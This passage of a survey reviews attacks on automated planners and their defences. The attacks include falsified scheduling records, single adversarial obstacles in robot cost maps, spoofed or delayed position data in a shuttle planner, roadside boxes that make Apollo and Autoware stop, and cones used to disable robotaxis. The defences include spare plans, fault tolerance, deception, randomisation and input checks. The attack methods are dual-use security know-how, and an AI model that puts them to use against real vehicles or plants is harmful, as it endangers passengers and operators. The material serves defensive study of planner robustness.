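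In a chemical plant, the production scheduler sets which materials go to which equipment and when, using databases that record the available stock and the state of each machine. Vie and colleagues argue that an intruder who gained control of the database server, for instance by tricking an employee into giving away a password, could alter the schedule by changing these records.

The effect of a false record depends on whether it hides a resource the plant has or lists one it lacks. If the database lists a working reactor as out of service, the planner loses every action that uses the reactor, which is a removal attack through the initial state. The plant can carry out the new schedule, but it may produce less or run a more expensive process. If the database lists an empty tank as full, the planner may return a low-cost schedule that fails halfway through, when the material runs out. Vie and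 colleagues mention quality problems and equipment failures as possible results of poor scheduling. The study they cite in support analyses how equipment failures contribute to chemical accidents. It does not show that an attacker has caused one by changing a schedule.

Data centres move virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware) between servers. A planner coordinates the moves to balance the load, save resources or keep sensitive work apart. Vie and colleagues point out that someone running a program in the data centre can generate extra computation or network traffic, which changes the measurements the planner uses.

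This attacker adds real load, which the monitoring system measures correctly, so checking whether the data is authentic would not reveal the attack. The closest equivalent on the road is a driver who causes a jam by driving slowly. A data centre customer could add such load without breaking in, but would usually have to pay for the computation. Vie and colleagues do not estimate how much load it would take to trigger a costly move, or whether an attacker could predict where the planner would send the affected machines.

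## How do false obstacles and altered sensor data affect a vehicle's local planner?

A local planner decides how a vehicle moves over the next few metres. It relies mostly on the vehicle's own sensors, whereas a route planner relies mostly on data from other people. An attacker can mislead the local planner by placing real objects where the sensors will detect them, sending the sensors false signals, or changing the data inside the vehicle.

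### From a sensor reading to a detour

Many robots record their surroundings in a cost map, a grid that shows how costly or dangerous each place is to cross. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) describes how a robot gets such a grid from a floor plan, an image in which each pixel's grey level shows whether that point is occupied. Software turns the image into a grid of free and occupied cells, and A* or one of its variants finds a path across it.

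A vehicle may keep two of these grids. The research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026) builds a global cost map from its stored map and a local one from its sensors alone. If an attacker marks free cells as occupied in the global map, the planner can no longer use moves into those cells, just as when Vie and colleagues put a wall in a maze. The vehicle takes a longer path, or stays where it is if no path remains. Its sensors could show that the cells are free, but the detour may keep the vehicle too far away to sense them. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a 2026 survey, warns that robots sharing one map can all end up with the same false entry.

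Whether false data causes a delay or a crash depends largely on the direction of the error.

| False data | Effect on the planner's input | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle that does not exist | Possible moves disappear | A detour or a stop |
| A real obstacle left out | Impossible moves appear | A cheaper plan that ends in a collision |
| A wrong position for the vehicle | Every obstacle shifts relative to the vehicle | Either |
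| A position that arrives late | The same, and worse at higher speed | Either |

A path that avoids both the real obstacles and a false one is safe to follow, so a false obstacle only delays the vehicle, unless the vehicle stops somewhere dangerous. Hiding a real obstacle lowers the plan cost but creates a danger.

### One false obstacle on a robot's path

In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the first kind of error on robots that plan with A*. Their attacker changes only the cost map, either with malicious software or by intercepting messages inside the robot. The attacker knows the map and the robot's position and goal, and adds only one obstacle to avoid attracting attention.

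To choose where to put the obstacle, the attacker computes the robot's original path, tries the obstacle at each step along it, and runs A* again each time. The attacker then picks the position that makes the new path longest. This is the exact method for removing one action, except that one obstacle can remove many moves. The search can miss a better position just beside the path, because it only tries positions on the path and a wide obstacle centred beside it might also block the way. Szvoren and colleagues chose an obstacle size that would force a long detour without closing every route.

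These calculations take time, so they run while the robot is moving. In a simulated warehouse, a wheeled TurtleBot drove from the centre to 23 different goals, three times each with the attack and three times each without it. The attack succeeded in 91.3% of cases. In the others, the obstacle appeared too late or in a place where the robot could easily avoid it. Szvoren and colleagues then repeated the attack on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in three small layouts.

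| Setting | Average delay | Relative delay | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | 17.78 s | 36.01% | 91.3% |
| Real robot, tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% | 100% |
| Real robot, turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% | 100% |
| Real robot, T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% | 100% |

The success rate is a poor measure of harm. The attack on the turn layout counts as fully successful, but a delay of a quarter of a second over three runs could be chance. In the tunnel, the obstacle forced the robot onto a completely different route and nearly doubled the trip time from about 12 seconds. The paper's abstract describes the delays on the real robot as more pronounced than in simulation, which is true only of the tunnel. The average delay over the three layouts was 32.49%, slightly below the warehouse figure.

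The attacker compares obstacle positions by the length of a path from the robot's original start, but the robot has already left that point when the obstacle appears. A different position might delay a robot that must turn back even more, so these delays may not be the worst possible. Szvoren and colleagues also did not compare the attack with obstacles placed at random along the path.

They contrast their attack with one they attribute to Wu and colleagues, which uses blind spots in a robot's sensors to make it plan a path through an obstacle it cannot see. They report collision rates of up to 90% for that attack, but the title of the paper they cite is about a new path-planning algorithm, so the figure is difficult to check.

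### A vehicle that is wrong about its own position

An attacker can falsify the vehicle's position instead of the obstacles. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists several ways to do this with false satellite signals, including one that makes a robot stop early by falsely placing it at its destination. Robots that navigate without satellites are also exposed, since an attacker can bias the motion or joint sensors they use to estimate their position.

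At a 2023 symposium, Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, in *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, measured how such errors affect OpenPlanner 2.5, a local planner used in a European programme of self-driving shuttles. The planner generates several tracks parallel to the main route and gives each one a cost:

C = w₁C_centre + w₂C_change + w₃C_ahead + w₄C_side + w₅C_view

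The five terms penalise leaving the central track, switching between tracks, the risk of a collision ahead, the risk of a collision at the side, and poor visibility. The weights w₁ to w₅ set their relative importance, and the vehicle follows the track with the lowest total. A false position changes the apparent distance to everything nearby, so it can alter the cost of all the tracks. The vehicle may then choose a track with a low computed cost even though its true cost is high.

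In the tests, a simulated vehicle overtook another that was moving at 3 m/s. The attacker had access to the overtaking vehicle's internal network and either shifted the reported position or delayed the position messages, which normally arrive every 20 milliseconds. At 6 m/s, the highest speed in the scenario, a one-second delay puts the reported position 6 metres behind the true one. Roberts and colleagues ran the simulation 300 times without an attack and 100 times for each attack.

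| Attack | Overtaking completed | Collision | Closer than 0.5 m | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% | 25% |
| Sideways shift, smallest (20–25 cm) | 24% | 24% | 11% | 41% |
| Sideways shift, medium | 2% | 5% | 11% | 82% |
| Sideways shift, largest (about 1 m) | 0% | 13% | 11% | 76% |
| Lengthways shift, smallest (20–25 cm) | 24% | 23% | 16% | 37% |
| Lengthways shift, medium | 5% | 58% | 9% | 28% |
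| Lengthways shift, largest (about 1 m) | 0% | 34% | 14% | 52% |
| Delay of 0.3 s | 51% | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Delay of 0.6 s | 47% | 21% | 8% | 24% |
| Delay of 1 s | 29% | 41% | 10% | 16% |

(In the remaining 4% of runs with a one-second delay, the vehicle did not finish.)

The figures in the first row add up to only 89.8%, which leaves about 30 of the 300 runs unexplained, whereas the results for every attack add up to 100%. A collision rate of 14.6% instead of 4.6% would account for the missing runs. It would also fit the paper's conclusion that short delays had little effect, because a rise from 4.6% to 20% would be large. The sharp drop in completed manoeuvres after a position shift does not depend on the collision rate in the first row.

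The medium sideways shift stopped almost every attempt to overtake, but only 5% of those runs ended in a collision. Usually the vehicle braked and got stuck in the passing lane. The medium lengthways shift prevented about as many manoeuvres but caused a collision in 58% of runs. The braking figures also include some physical damage, because Roberts and colleagues counted a crash into the kerb as a braking violation.

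The simulation skipped the sensors and supplied positions directly to the planner, which completed only about half of its attempts even without an attack. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about a working shuttle. Roberts and colleagues do report similar behaviour in a real shuttle with a position error of about one metre, and someone had to use the emergency brake. They consider an error of that size easy to notice, and suggest that an attacker would do better with shifts of 20 to 30 cm, which could be mistaken for noise.

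### Boxes beside an empty road

An attacker does not need access to the vehicle if ordinary objects can make its planner abandon its plan. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes PlanFuzz, a program that tests the behavioural layer of driving software for this weakness. PlanFuzz looks for planners that react to objects that should make no difference, such as boxes and parked bicycles off the road, or vehicles that stay in their own lanes. It excludes obstacles in the vehicle's way, since stopping for those is correct.

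The tester first writes down what the planner must do in a given situation. For example, if every stationary object lies outside the lane, the vehicle must keep driving. PlanFuzz then takes a recorded driving scene and searches for a counterexample:

1. Add objects at random, and move any that break the rules to the nearest permitted position.
2. Run the planner and measure how close its code came to a decision to stop or give up the manoeuvre.
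3. Keep the scenes that came closest, vary their objects and repeat.

The second step compares the numbers the code uses to make decisions, so PlanFuzz can detect that a box has brought the planner closer to stopping even if the vehicle is still driving. In repeated tests on suitable scenes, PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds when it varied the objects without this guidance. A standard testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

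Wan and colleagues found nine flaws in two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. Eight could prevent the vehicle from reaching its destination, and seven of those could make it stop permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop.

One flaw in Apollo comes down to simple arithmetic. The planner keeps 0.4 m away from every stationary object, even one outside the lane. With a box just beyond each edge of a lane 2.7 m wide, the planner calculates the usable width as

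2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 m

The vehicle is 2.11 m wide, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked. With only one box, 2.3 m would remain and the vehicle would drive on. The two boxes are harmful only as a pair, like the two loading actions in the air cargo task.

Autoware keeps 1.2 m away from obstacles, so the boxes can stand more than 80 cm outside a narrow lane and still make it stop. In a simulation with the complete driving system, the vehicle stopped about 10 m before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also tested a real car with a laser scanner, which a person drove for safety past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a 3.5 m lane in a car park. Autoware's planner processed the recorded sensor data and output a stop decision for every frame.

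Two bicycles parked off the road at a junction with stop signs made an Apollo vehicle wait forever, because the planner treated them as traffic that had arrived first. In another attack, the attacker follows closely in the same lane, which can make Apollo's planner treat the next lane as occupied. The vehicle then misses its turn and has to find a new, longer route. If the attacker keeps following, the vehicle may never arrive.

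Only one of the nine flaws appears to be a programming mistake. The other eight come from safety margins that are too large for the situation, and reducing those margins could cause the collisions they are meant to prevent. Wan and colleagues tested software available at the time and had no access to the private code of commercial robotaxis.

### Making an optimiser or controller fail

Many drone planners start with a rough trajectory and improve it step by step, reducing a cost that combines smooth flight with distance from obstacles. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, write this cost as

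f(x, a) = w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a)

where x is the trajectory and a describes the obstacles. J_d measures how well the trajectory suits the drone, and J_c penalises closeness to obstacles. The attacker flies a second drone, which is itself an obstacle, and so controls part of a.

The attacker tries to make the planner's cost function hard to minimize. Near its lowest point, the function may rise steeply in one direction and very gently in another, like a long, narrow valley. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. When it is high, a large step overshoots in the steep direction and a small step makes little progress in the gentle one, so the planner may run out of time or return a bad trajectory.

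An outsider cannot calculate the condition number but can see how sharply the target drone turns. Vemprala and Kapoor use large turns as a sign that the planner's calculation has become difficult. Their attacking drone flies no faster than its target and keeps moving to the side that should make the next calculation harder. The table gives results from 100 simulated trials per setting among many fixed obstacles. The cautious settings put more weight on avoiding collisions.

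| Planner | Setting | Reached goal, no attacker | Reached goal, attacker | Hit a fixed obstacle, attacker | Hit the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS solver | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Loco, BFGS solver | Cautious | 99% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast, L-BFGS solver | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Fast, L-BFGS solver | Cautious | 100% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP solver | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
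| Fast, SLSQP solver | Cautious | 100% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

Vemprala and Kapoor also tested a second drone that flew in a random straight line. The target reached its goal in 90% of those trials, so most of the damage came from where the attacker flew rather than from its presence. More caution helped the target here, whereas excessive caution made Apollo and Autoware vulnerable.

Siyyal and colleagues study an attacker who has taken control of the drone's motors. A drone's normal controller repeatedly chooses the motor commands for the next few moments that minimise a cost, such as the deviation from the planned course. In 2016, Lipp and Boyd proposed an antagonistic controller that maximises this cost instead. Siyyal, Maestre and colleagues (2025), in *A Constraints-aware Antagonistic Controller with Disturbance-adaptive Attacks*, extend it to allow for disturbances such as wind:

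max over U of [ min over W of J(U, W) ]

Here U is the sequence of commands, W is the wind disturbance and J is the cost. The formula has the same form as the one for a removal attack, but the victim's planner no longer minimises the cost. Because the attacker issues the commands, only the wind can limit the cost.

For the costs in this study, the worst commands always set each motor to its upper or lower limit. With four motors and five time steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such command sequences.

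Siyyal and colleagues argue that the attacker should aim to break safety limits directly, since an attack can sometimes do this without driving the cost as high as possible. In a simple example where a value must stay between −5 and 5, the original attack pushed it past the upper limit at a final cost of 50.4, and the new one pushed it past the lower limit at 47.3. In a simulated quadrotor, the two attacks looked much the same, both tipping the drone to about 90 degrees, so the new method's practical advantage remains unproven.

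### How far do results about discrete plans carry over?

Results about removal attacks apply directly to the grid search that Szvoren and colleagues attacked. They also apply to part of OpenPlanner's task, because blocking one of its parallel tracks removes an option. A false position instead changes the costs of many options at once and can make a bad one look better.

Adding an obstacle can never lower the least cost in continuous space, just as on a grid. But a planner that improves one trajectory step by step may find only the best one nearby. If it returns a higher-cost trajectory after an obstacle is added, the least cost may not have risen, as is also true with a satisficing planner.

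On a grid without diagonal moves, a detour adds at least two steps, but in open space a robot may pass a small box by turning very slightly. The harm depends more on the space available to pass than on the number of obstacles, which is why one obstacle nearly doubled the trip through the tunnel. It also depends on speed and braking distance, which a plan cost based only on distance leaves out.

Little research addresses these attacks directly. Tang and colleagues note that most attacks on robot arms target perception or the choice of grip, and they know of only one closely related attack that uses obstacles to attack the planner.

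### Robotaxis and traffic cones

Robotaxis provide the clearest cases of easy obstruction outside the laboratory. In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling empty Cruise and Waymo cars in San Francisco by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet (Stumpf, 2023, *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*). Because the cone moves with the car, the car can't detour around it as it might around a cone in the road, and has to wait for someone to remove it.

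Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which part of the software makes the cars stop. Waymo told Stumpf that the group misunderstood how its vehicles work. According to Fortune (2023), Cruise had said earlier that year that its cars sometimes enter a "fail state" and pause when unsure of the safest path.

The tactic continued after those protests. In Denver, a man allegedly blocked Waymo cars with his own car, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs at them. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, reports that Waymo attributed at least 30 incidents to him and put the cleaning costs at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. The district attorney declined to file charges. A ring of cones removes every move out of the car's current position, so it works like a cut around the starting point.

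Stopping can also endanger passengers. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) relays a New York Times account of a man who punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026. The car did not move while he stood close to it, and Waymo's support staff told the three passengers to stay inside. It drove off after about six minutes, when he had stepped far enough away. A planner that measures only travel time would account for the delay but not the danger to the passengers.

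Cars can also get stuck without an attacker. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stalled Waymos blocked streets and the company paused its service, according to The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*. On 4 July 2026, Waymos blocked junctions there after a fireworks show, leaving some people stuck behind them for more than three hours. Small (2026), citing the New York Times, adds that at least two Waymos drove over exploding fireworks that night and one caught fire.

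## How can planners be made less vulnerable?

Vie and colleagues see a dilemma in defending a planner. Always returning the least-cost plan makes the planner predictable, which helps the attacker, but choosing a less predictable plan may mean accepting a higher cost, which is what the attacker wanted.

The dilemma is often less severe than it sounds, because being unpredictable can do much less harm than an attack. Suppose a courier can take a 10-minute route or a 12-minute one. An attacker can add 20 minutes to one route but must choose it before the courier sets out, and the courier finds out too late to switch. Always taking the shorter route takes 10 minutes on a normal day and 30 during an attack. Choosing by coin toss takes an average of 11 minutes on a normal day and 21 during an attack, whichever route the attacker picks.

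The coin costs one minute when nobody attacks and saves nine when somebody does. If q is the probability of an attack, e the extra cost on a normal day and s the saving on a day with an attack, being unpredictable is worthwhile when

(1 − q)e < qs

which here means an attack on more than one day in ten.

An agent can sometimes make its plan harder to predict without raising the plan's cost. The air cargo task, for example, has 24 least-cost plans, each with a cost of 6, and the agent can choose among them at random. This helps only against an attacker who has to guess the plan. An offline attacker who removes the right actions raises the least cost itself, so no choice of plan can avoid the increase.

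Most defences limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack. Input checks and second planners instead detect tampering, so somebody still has to decide how to respond.

| Defence | Purpose | Fails if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare plans | Limit damage | One change disables them all | Proof |
| Protecting chosen actions | Limit damage | The analysis leaves out an attack | Benchmark tests |
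| Fault-tolerant planning | Limit damage | More actions fail than the plan allows for | Guarantee within the model |
| Hiding the destination | Limit damage | The attacker learns the goal | Simulations on grids |
| Choosing plans at random | Limit damage | The attacker sees the choice | Theory |
| Publishing altered road lengths | Deter attacks | The attacker measures the roads | Tests on networks |
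| Comparing independent sources | Detect tampering | The attacker controls enough of them | Argument |
| A second planner | Detect tampering | Both planners use the same false data | Proposal |
| Recovery | Limit damage | The recovery planner uses false data | Earlier work on accidental failures |

### Spare plans

If a task has k + 1 least-cost plans and no two of them share an action, removing k actions cannot raise the task's least cost. Each removed action belongs to at most one of these plans, so at least one plan remains usable at the original cost.

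This is why the air cargo task, which has two single-plane plans, withstands any single removal. A third plane at SFO could also do the whole job alone at a cost of 6, so any two removals would be harmless, including the 23 pairs that make the original task unsolvable.

The argument also works for plans that cost more than the minimum. If no two of k + 1 plans share an action and none costs more than C, the least cost after removing k actions is at most C. A slow but separate backup plan therefore limits the damage.

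Separate plans are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a task's least-cost plans use the actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Every two plans share an action, but removing any one action leaves one plan intact, so the least cost stays the same. In general, removing any k actions leaves the least cost unchanged exactly when no set of k actions contains at least one action from every least-cost plan. This is much harder to check, because a large task may have too many least-cost plans to list.

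On a road map, having k + 1 separate shortest routes is also necessary. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of shortest routes with no road in common equals the smallest number of closures that breaks every shortest route. This equality does not generally hold for planning tasks, because removing one grounded action can delete many edges of the state graph.

A single attack may stop two plans even if they have no action in common. For example, the plans may use different planes that both need the same runway at JFK, so closing it would stop both. A designer should therefore group all the actions that one attack could disable, and look for plans that have no group in common.

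Spare plans do not help if the attacker adds false options instead of removing real ones. If the input lists a blocked road as open, the planner may choose it because it appears fastest, however many good alternatives exist.

### Finding weak points before deployment

Speicher and colleagues propose Stackelberg planning to measure how well a system withstands sabotage. The designer lists the changes an attacker could make, and leader-follower search computes the Pareto frontier of the attacker's cost against the plan cost.

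The frontiers for two transport domains vary widely. In many tasks, a saboteur can make the goal unreachable at very little cost. In others, the saboteur can't raise the plan cost, or can raise it only slightly or at a high cost.

A designer can use the frontier to decide what to protect. On Torralba and colleagues' small road map, blocking A–G raises the driver's least cost from 5 to 16, and blocking F–G as well makes it infinite. To see the effect of protecting a road, the designer removes the saboteur's option to block it and recomputes the frontier.

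| Protected road | Highest cost the saboteur can force |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite |
| D–E | Infinite |
| F–G | 16 |
| A–G | 5 |

Guarding D–E would waste money. Guarding A–G prevents all damage, but the designer might prefer to guard F–G if that is much easier and the driver can tolerate a cost of 16.

When there are many candidates, the designer can narrow the choice by looking at the worst attack on the frontier. At least one of the actions it removes has to be protected, or the same attack will still work. Protecting every action in one least-cost plan is always enough, whatever the attacker's budget. In the air cargo task, that means protecting six of the 20 actions. Protecting fewer than six cannot rule out all damage, even against a budget of two, because there are six pairs of actions whose removal makes the task unsolvable (one is the pair of flights from SFO to JFK). The pairs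 have no actions in common, so the designer has to protect at least one action in each.

This analysis covers only the attacks that the designer thought to include. It also covers only one task at a time, so a road network that serves many different deliveries needs many runs. If a task is so large that the designer has to use a satisficing planner, the result is no longer a guarantee.

### Plans that allow for failures

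A fault-tolerant planner prepares for failures before the agent acts. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) describes k-admissible plans, which guarantee that the agent reaches the goal even if an operation fails up to k times. The method translates the problem into an ordinary planning task, so a standard planner can solve it.

A contingency plan has to contain alternatives. *Planning for Contingencies* gives the example of a driver who should try Western Avenue but use Ashland if Western is blocked. The plan includes an explicit step where the driver decides which route to take.

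A plan that tolerates failed actions may not withstand the removal of an action. If a failed action changes nothing, a plan that simply allows k further attempts is k-admissible, but it is useless if an attacker has removed the action, because every attempt fails. To withstand removal attacks, the planner has to treat a failed action as unavailable for the rest of the task.

The guarantee also ensures only that the agent can reach the goal, without limiting the cost. For example, if the agent in the air cargo task loses an unloading action just before using it, it can still finish, but at a total cost of 10 instead of 6.

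*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) shows how making a plan more robust can lengthen it. Its planner has an incomplete description of what its actions need and do, and a plan's robustness is the probability that it will work. In one Logistics task, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan by over a third, from 48 actions to 66, and the longer plan might still fail more often than not.

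Similar work on robots deals with broken parts. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (2024) accounts for each component's reliability when choosing a plan, so the robot may take a completely different approach instead of leaving failures to its low-level controller. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) computes plans with a guaranteed probability of reaching the target despite actuator failures. It contrasts this with the standard practice of doing the best one can after detecting a fault.

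The probability that a component fails by accident is a poor guide to whether an attacker will disable it. A thruster that breaks on one mission in a thousand hardly affects the calculated risk, but an attacker may disable it because the plan depends on it. A guarantee against an attacker has to hold for every set of k failures, however unlikely each set would be by accident.

### Hiding the destination

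Every attacker in Vie and colleagues' experiments knew the goal. The researchers suggest that secrecy and deception might be the only way to prevent an attacker from interfering with a plan. In deceptive path planning, the agent moves so that an observer can't tell where it is going until late in the trip.

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, point out that earlier methods assume an observer who only watches. Their observer can also interfere, for example by placing an obstacle at one of several known points. The observer estimates the probability of each possible goal G from the agent's current position s:

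P(G | s) is proportional to P(G) × exp(V_G(s) − V_G(s₀))

where s₀ is the starting point, P(G) is the observer's initial belief and V_G(s) is, roughly, minus the remaining cost of reaching G from s. A goal therefore becomes more probable as the agent gets closer to it. The observer then picks the obstacle that would raise the expected cost most, and the agent tries to make the observer pick one that does little harm.

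Suppose a courier is driving to a northern depot, but an observer thinks the destination could also be a southern one. The observer can place an obstacle that adds 10 minutes to the northern trip or one that adds 8 minutes to the southern trip. If the courier first drives south until the observer thinks the northern depot is only 40% likely, the expected delay is 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes from the northern obstacle and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 minutes from the southern one. The observer therefore places the southern obstacle, and the courier loses only the time spent on the detour.

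Suttle and colleagues tested this on two small grids. The new method was most useful if the obstacle appeared during a critical window, when a small change in the agent's position strongly affects the observer's belief and an obstacle strongly affects the path. The window covered steps 1 to 5 on one grid and steps 19 to 30 on the other. When the obstacle appeared in the window, the agent's total path was shorter than a cautious planner's, or about as short. The cautious planner always assumes the worst obstacle. Outside the window, the results were mixed. Even inside the second grid's window, an older method that keeps the destination ambiguous did better if the obstacle appeared after step 26.

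Deception also wears off. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent make 400 trips on grids with five possible goals. On each trip, a neural network predicted the goal from roughly the first half of the path and was then given the correct answer. Methods that worked well at first became steadily less effective because the network learned to recognise their typical paths.

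Cao and colleagues' own method changes the agent's behaviour after every trip and tries to anticipate what the observer will learn next. It kept the observer uncertain for longer but made the agent's paths slightly longer. In a further test, pirates chased the agent towards the goal the observer thought most likely. With every method, the pirates caught the agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slowest with the new method. The agent had an unusual advantage in these tests because it received the observer's predictions after each trip.

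Defenders can also deceive an attacker who is the one planning, such as a network intruder. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a thief walking through a showroom whose doors seem to open at random, while a hidden defender opens the ones that lead to a trap. The defender may interfere only a limited number of times, because the method fails if the thief suspects that someone controls the doors.

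None of this works against someone with access to the planner's input, which states the goal openly.

### Choosing a plan at random

The courier with two routes can work out by hand how often to take each. For a large task, neither side can list all its options. Edelkamp, Rytíř and colleagues, in *Towards Adversarial Geometric Planning*, propose to use the double-oracle method, which starts with one plan for each side and adds others only as needed:

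1. Compute the best probabilities for both sides, using only the plans listed so far.
2. Find the agent's best reply to the attacker's probabilities, and the attacker's best reply to the agent's.
3. Add these replies to the lists and repeat, until neither side can improve.

In the courier's case, the lists soon contain both routes and an attack on each. The courier then takes each route half the time, and the attacker delays the shorter one with a probability of 0.55. The two routes now have the same expected time:

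10 + 0.55 × 20 = 12 + 0.45 × 20 = 21 minutes

A third route of 25 minutes would never be worth adding, because it is slower than 21 minutes even if nobody ever attacks it.

Turning the attacker's probabilities into action costs lets an ordinary planner find the agent's reply. Edelkamp and colleagues describe earlier work that did this by giving certain critical actions a cost that reflects the probability of carrying them out before the opponent acts. Their own paper is a project proposal without results.

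The method helps only if the attacker has to commit to an attack before seeing the agent's choice. The same is true of the random routes that improve on the 2k + 1 bound for hidden blockages.

### Publishing altered road lengths

An attacker who wants to force traffic onto a particular route has to know the road lengths. In *Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks*, Miller and colleagues let the defender publish a map with altered lengths. The defender tries to make an attack as unlikely as possible while still sending users along the truly shortest routes and keeping the published lengths of those routes close to the real ones.

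Publishing a map with altered lengths is a Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds to the map. Finding the best alterations is NP-hard, but on both artificial and real networks, Miller and colleagues' heuristics often achieved the lowest theoretically possible cost to the defender. The defence depends on the attacker trusting the published map, and an attacker who can time a few trips may be able to recover the true lengths.

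### Checking the input

A planner can't always detect a false task by examining it. Suppose an attacker deletes "load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO" and leaves everything else consistent. The altered task would accurately describe an airport where the loader for plane 1 has broken down. The planner's input is identical in both cases, so any test of that input alone will either miss the attack or raise a false alarm at the airport with the broken loader.

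The operator needs information from elsewhere to tell the two cases apart. For parts of the task that rarely change, a protected copy may be enough. If an optimal planner solves both versions, a difference in plan cost shows that the alteration mattered. Checking only that the plan is valid in the protected copy will not reveal a removal. A protected copy does not work for traffic or road closures, which change all the time for legitimate reasons.

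A planner needs a second source for live data, such as a roadside camera to confirm a traffic jam that phones report. If two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three sources, a majority vote gives the right answer as long as no more than one is wrong. The sources must be independent, so two navigation apps that buy data from the same phones count as one.

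Comparing sources will not expose an attacker who actually blocks a road or overloads a server, so only defences that limit the damage help against such an attack.

### A second planner

After testing false position data on a shuttle's local planner, Roberts and colleagues suggest running a second planner alongside the first. If the two produce different results, someone may be attacking the vehicle. It can then stop safely and wait for a person, or let the second planner take over. They say the second planner must be isolated so that an attacker can't compromise both at once. They did not build or test such a system.

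A second planner needs its own sensors, or at least its own estimate of the vehicle's position. If both planners read the same position messages, false messages will lead both to the same wrong answer, even if they run separate software.

Planners can also disagree when nobody has interfered. Two optimal planners could return different plans for the air cargo task, so it makes more sense to compare the plans' costs than the plans. Two satisficing planners might return plans with different costs. For a vehicle, the operator has to decide how large a disagreement counts as suspicious. The smallest position shifts in the shuttle experiments could pass for sensor noise, so a threshold low enough to catch them might make the vehicle stop often for no reason. An attacker who only wants the vehicle to stop could also trigger the alarm.

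Late messages are easier to detect. Even the shortest delay that Roberts and colleagues tested was 15 times the normal interval between position messages. A simple check of each message's age would have caught all three delays, provided the attacker could not forge the time stamps.

### Recovering from an attack

If an attack succeeds, the agent can try to recover. Vie and colleagues point to research on failure recovery, including a method by Arshad and colleagues for distributed computer systems. The operator defines an acceptable recovered state, and a planner finds a way to reach it from the current failure. Vie and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to target the recovery planner too. If that planner reads the same altered records as the original planner, it may choose another action that the attacker has already blocked.

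An agent can also accept a less ambitious goal. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* describes planning with several levels of assumptions and goals, so that the agent can fall back to a lower level if the world does not behave as expected. The agent could also tolerate a set number of failures before falling back. A delivery robot might first look for another route, then try to leave the parcel at a nearby collection point, and return to its base if that fails too.

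Whether an agent can recover depends on what it has already done. A robot that has used most of its battery on a detour may be unable to reach its destination even if it knows a clear route. An operator can guard against this by requiring the robot to keep enough charge to return to base, but the reserve limits how far it can travel on every trip, even when nobody attacks.
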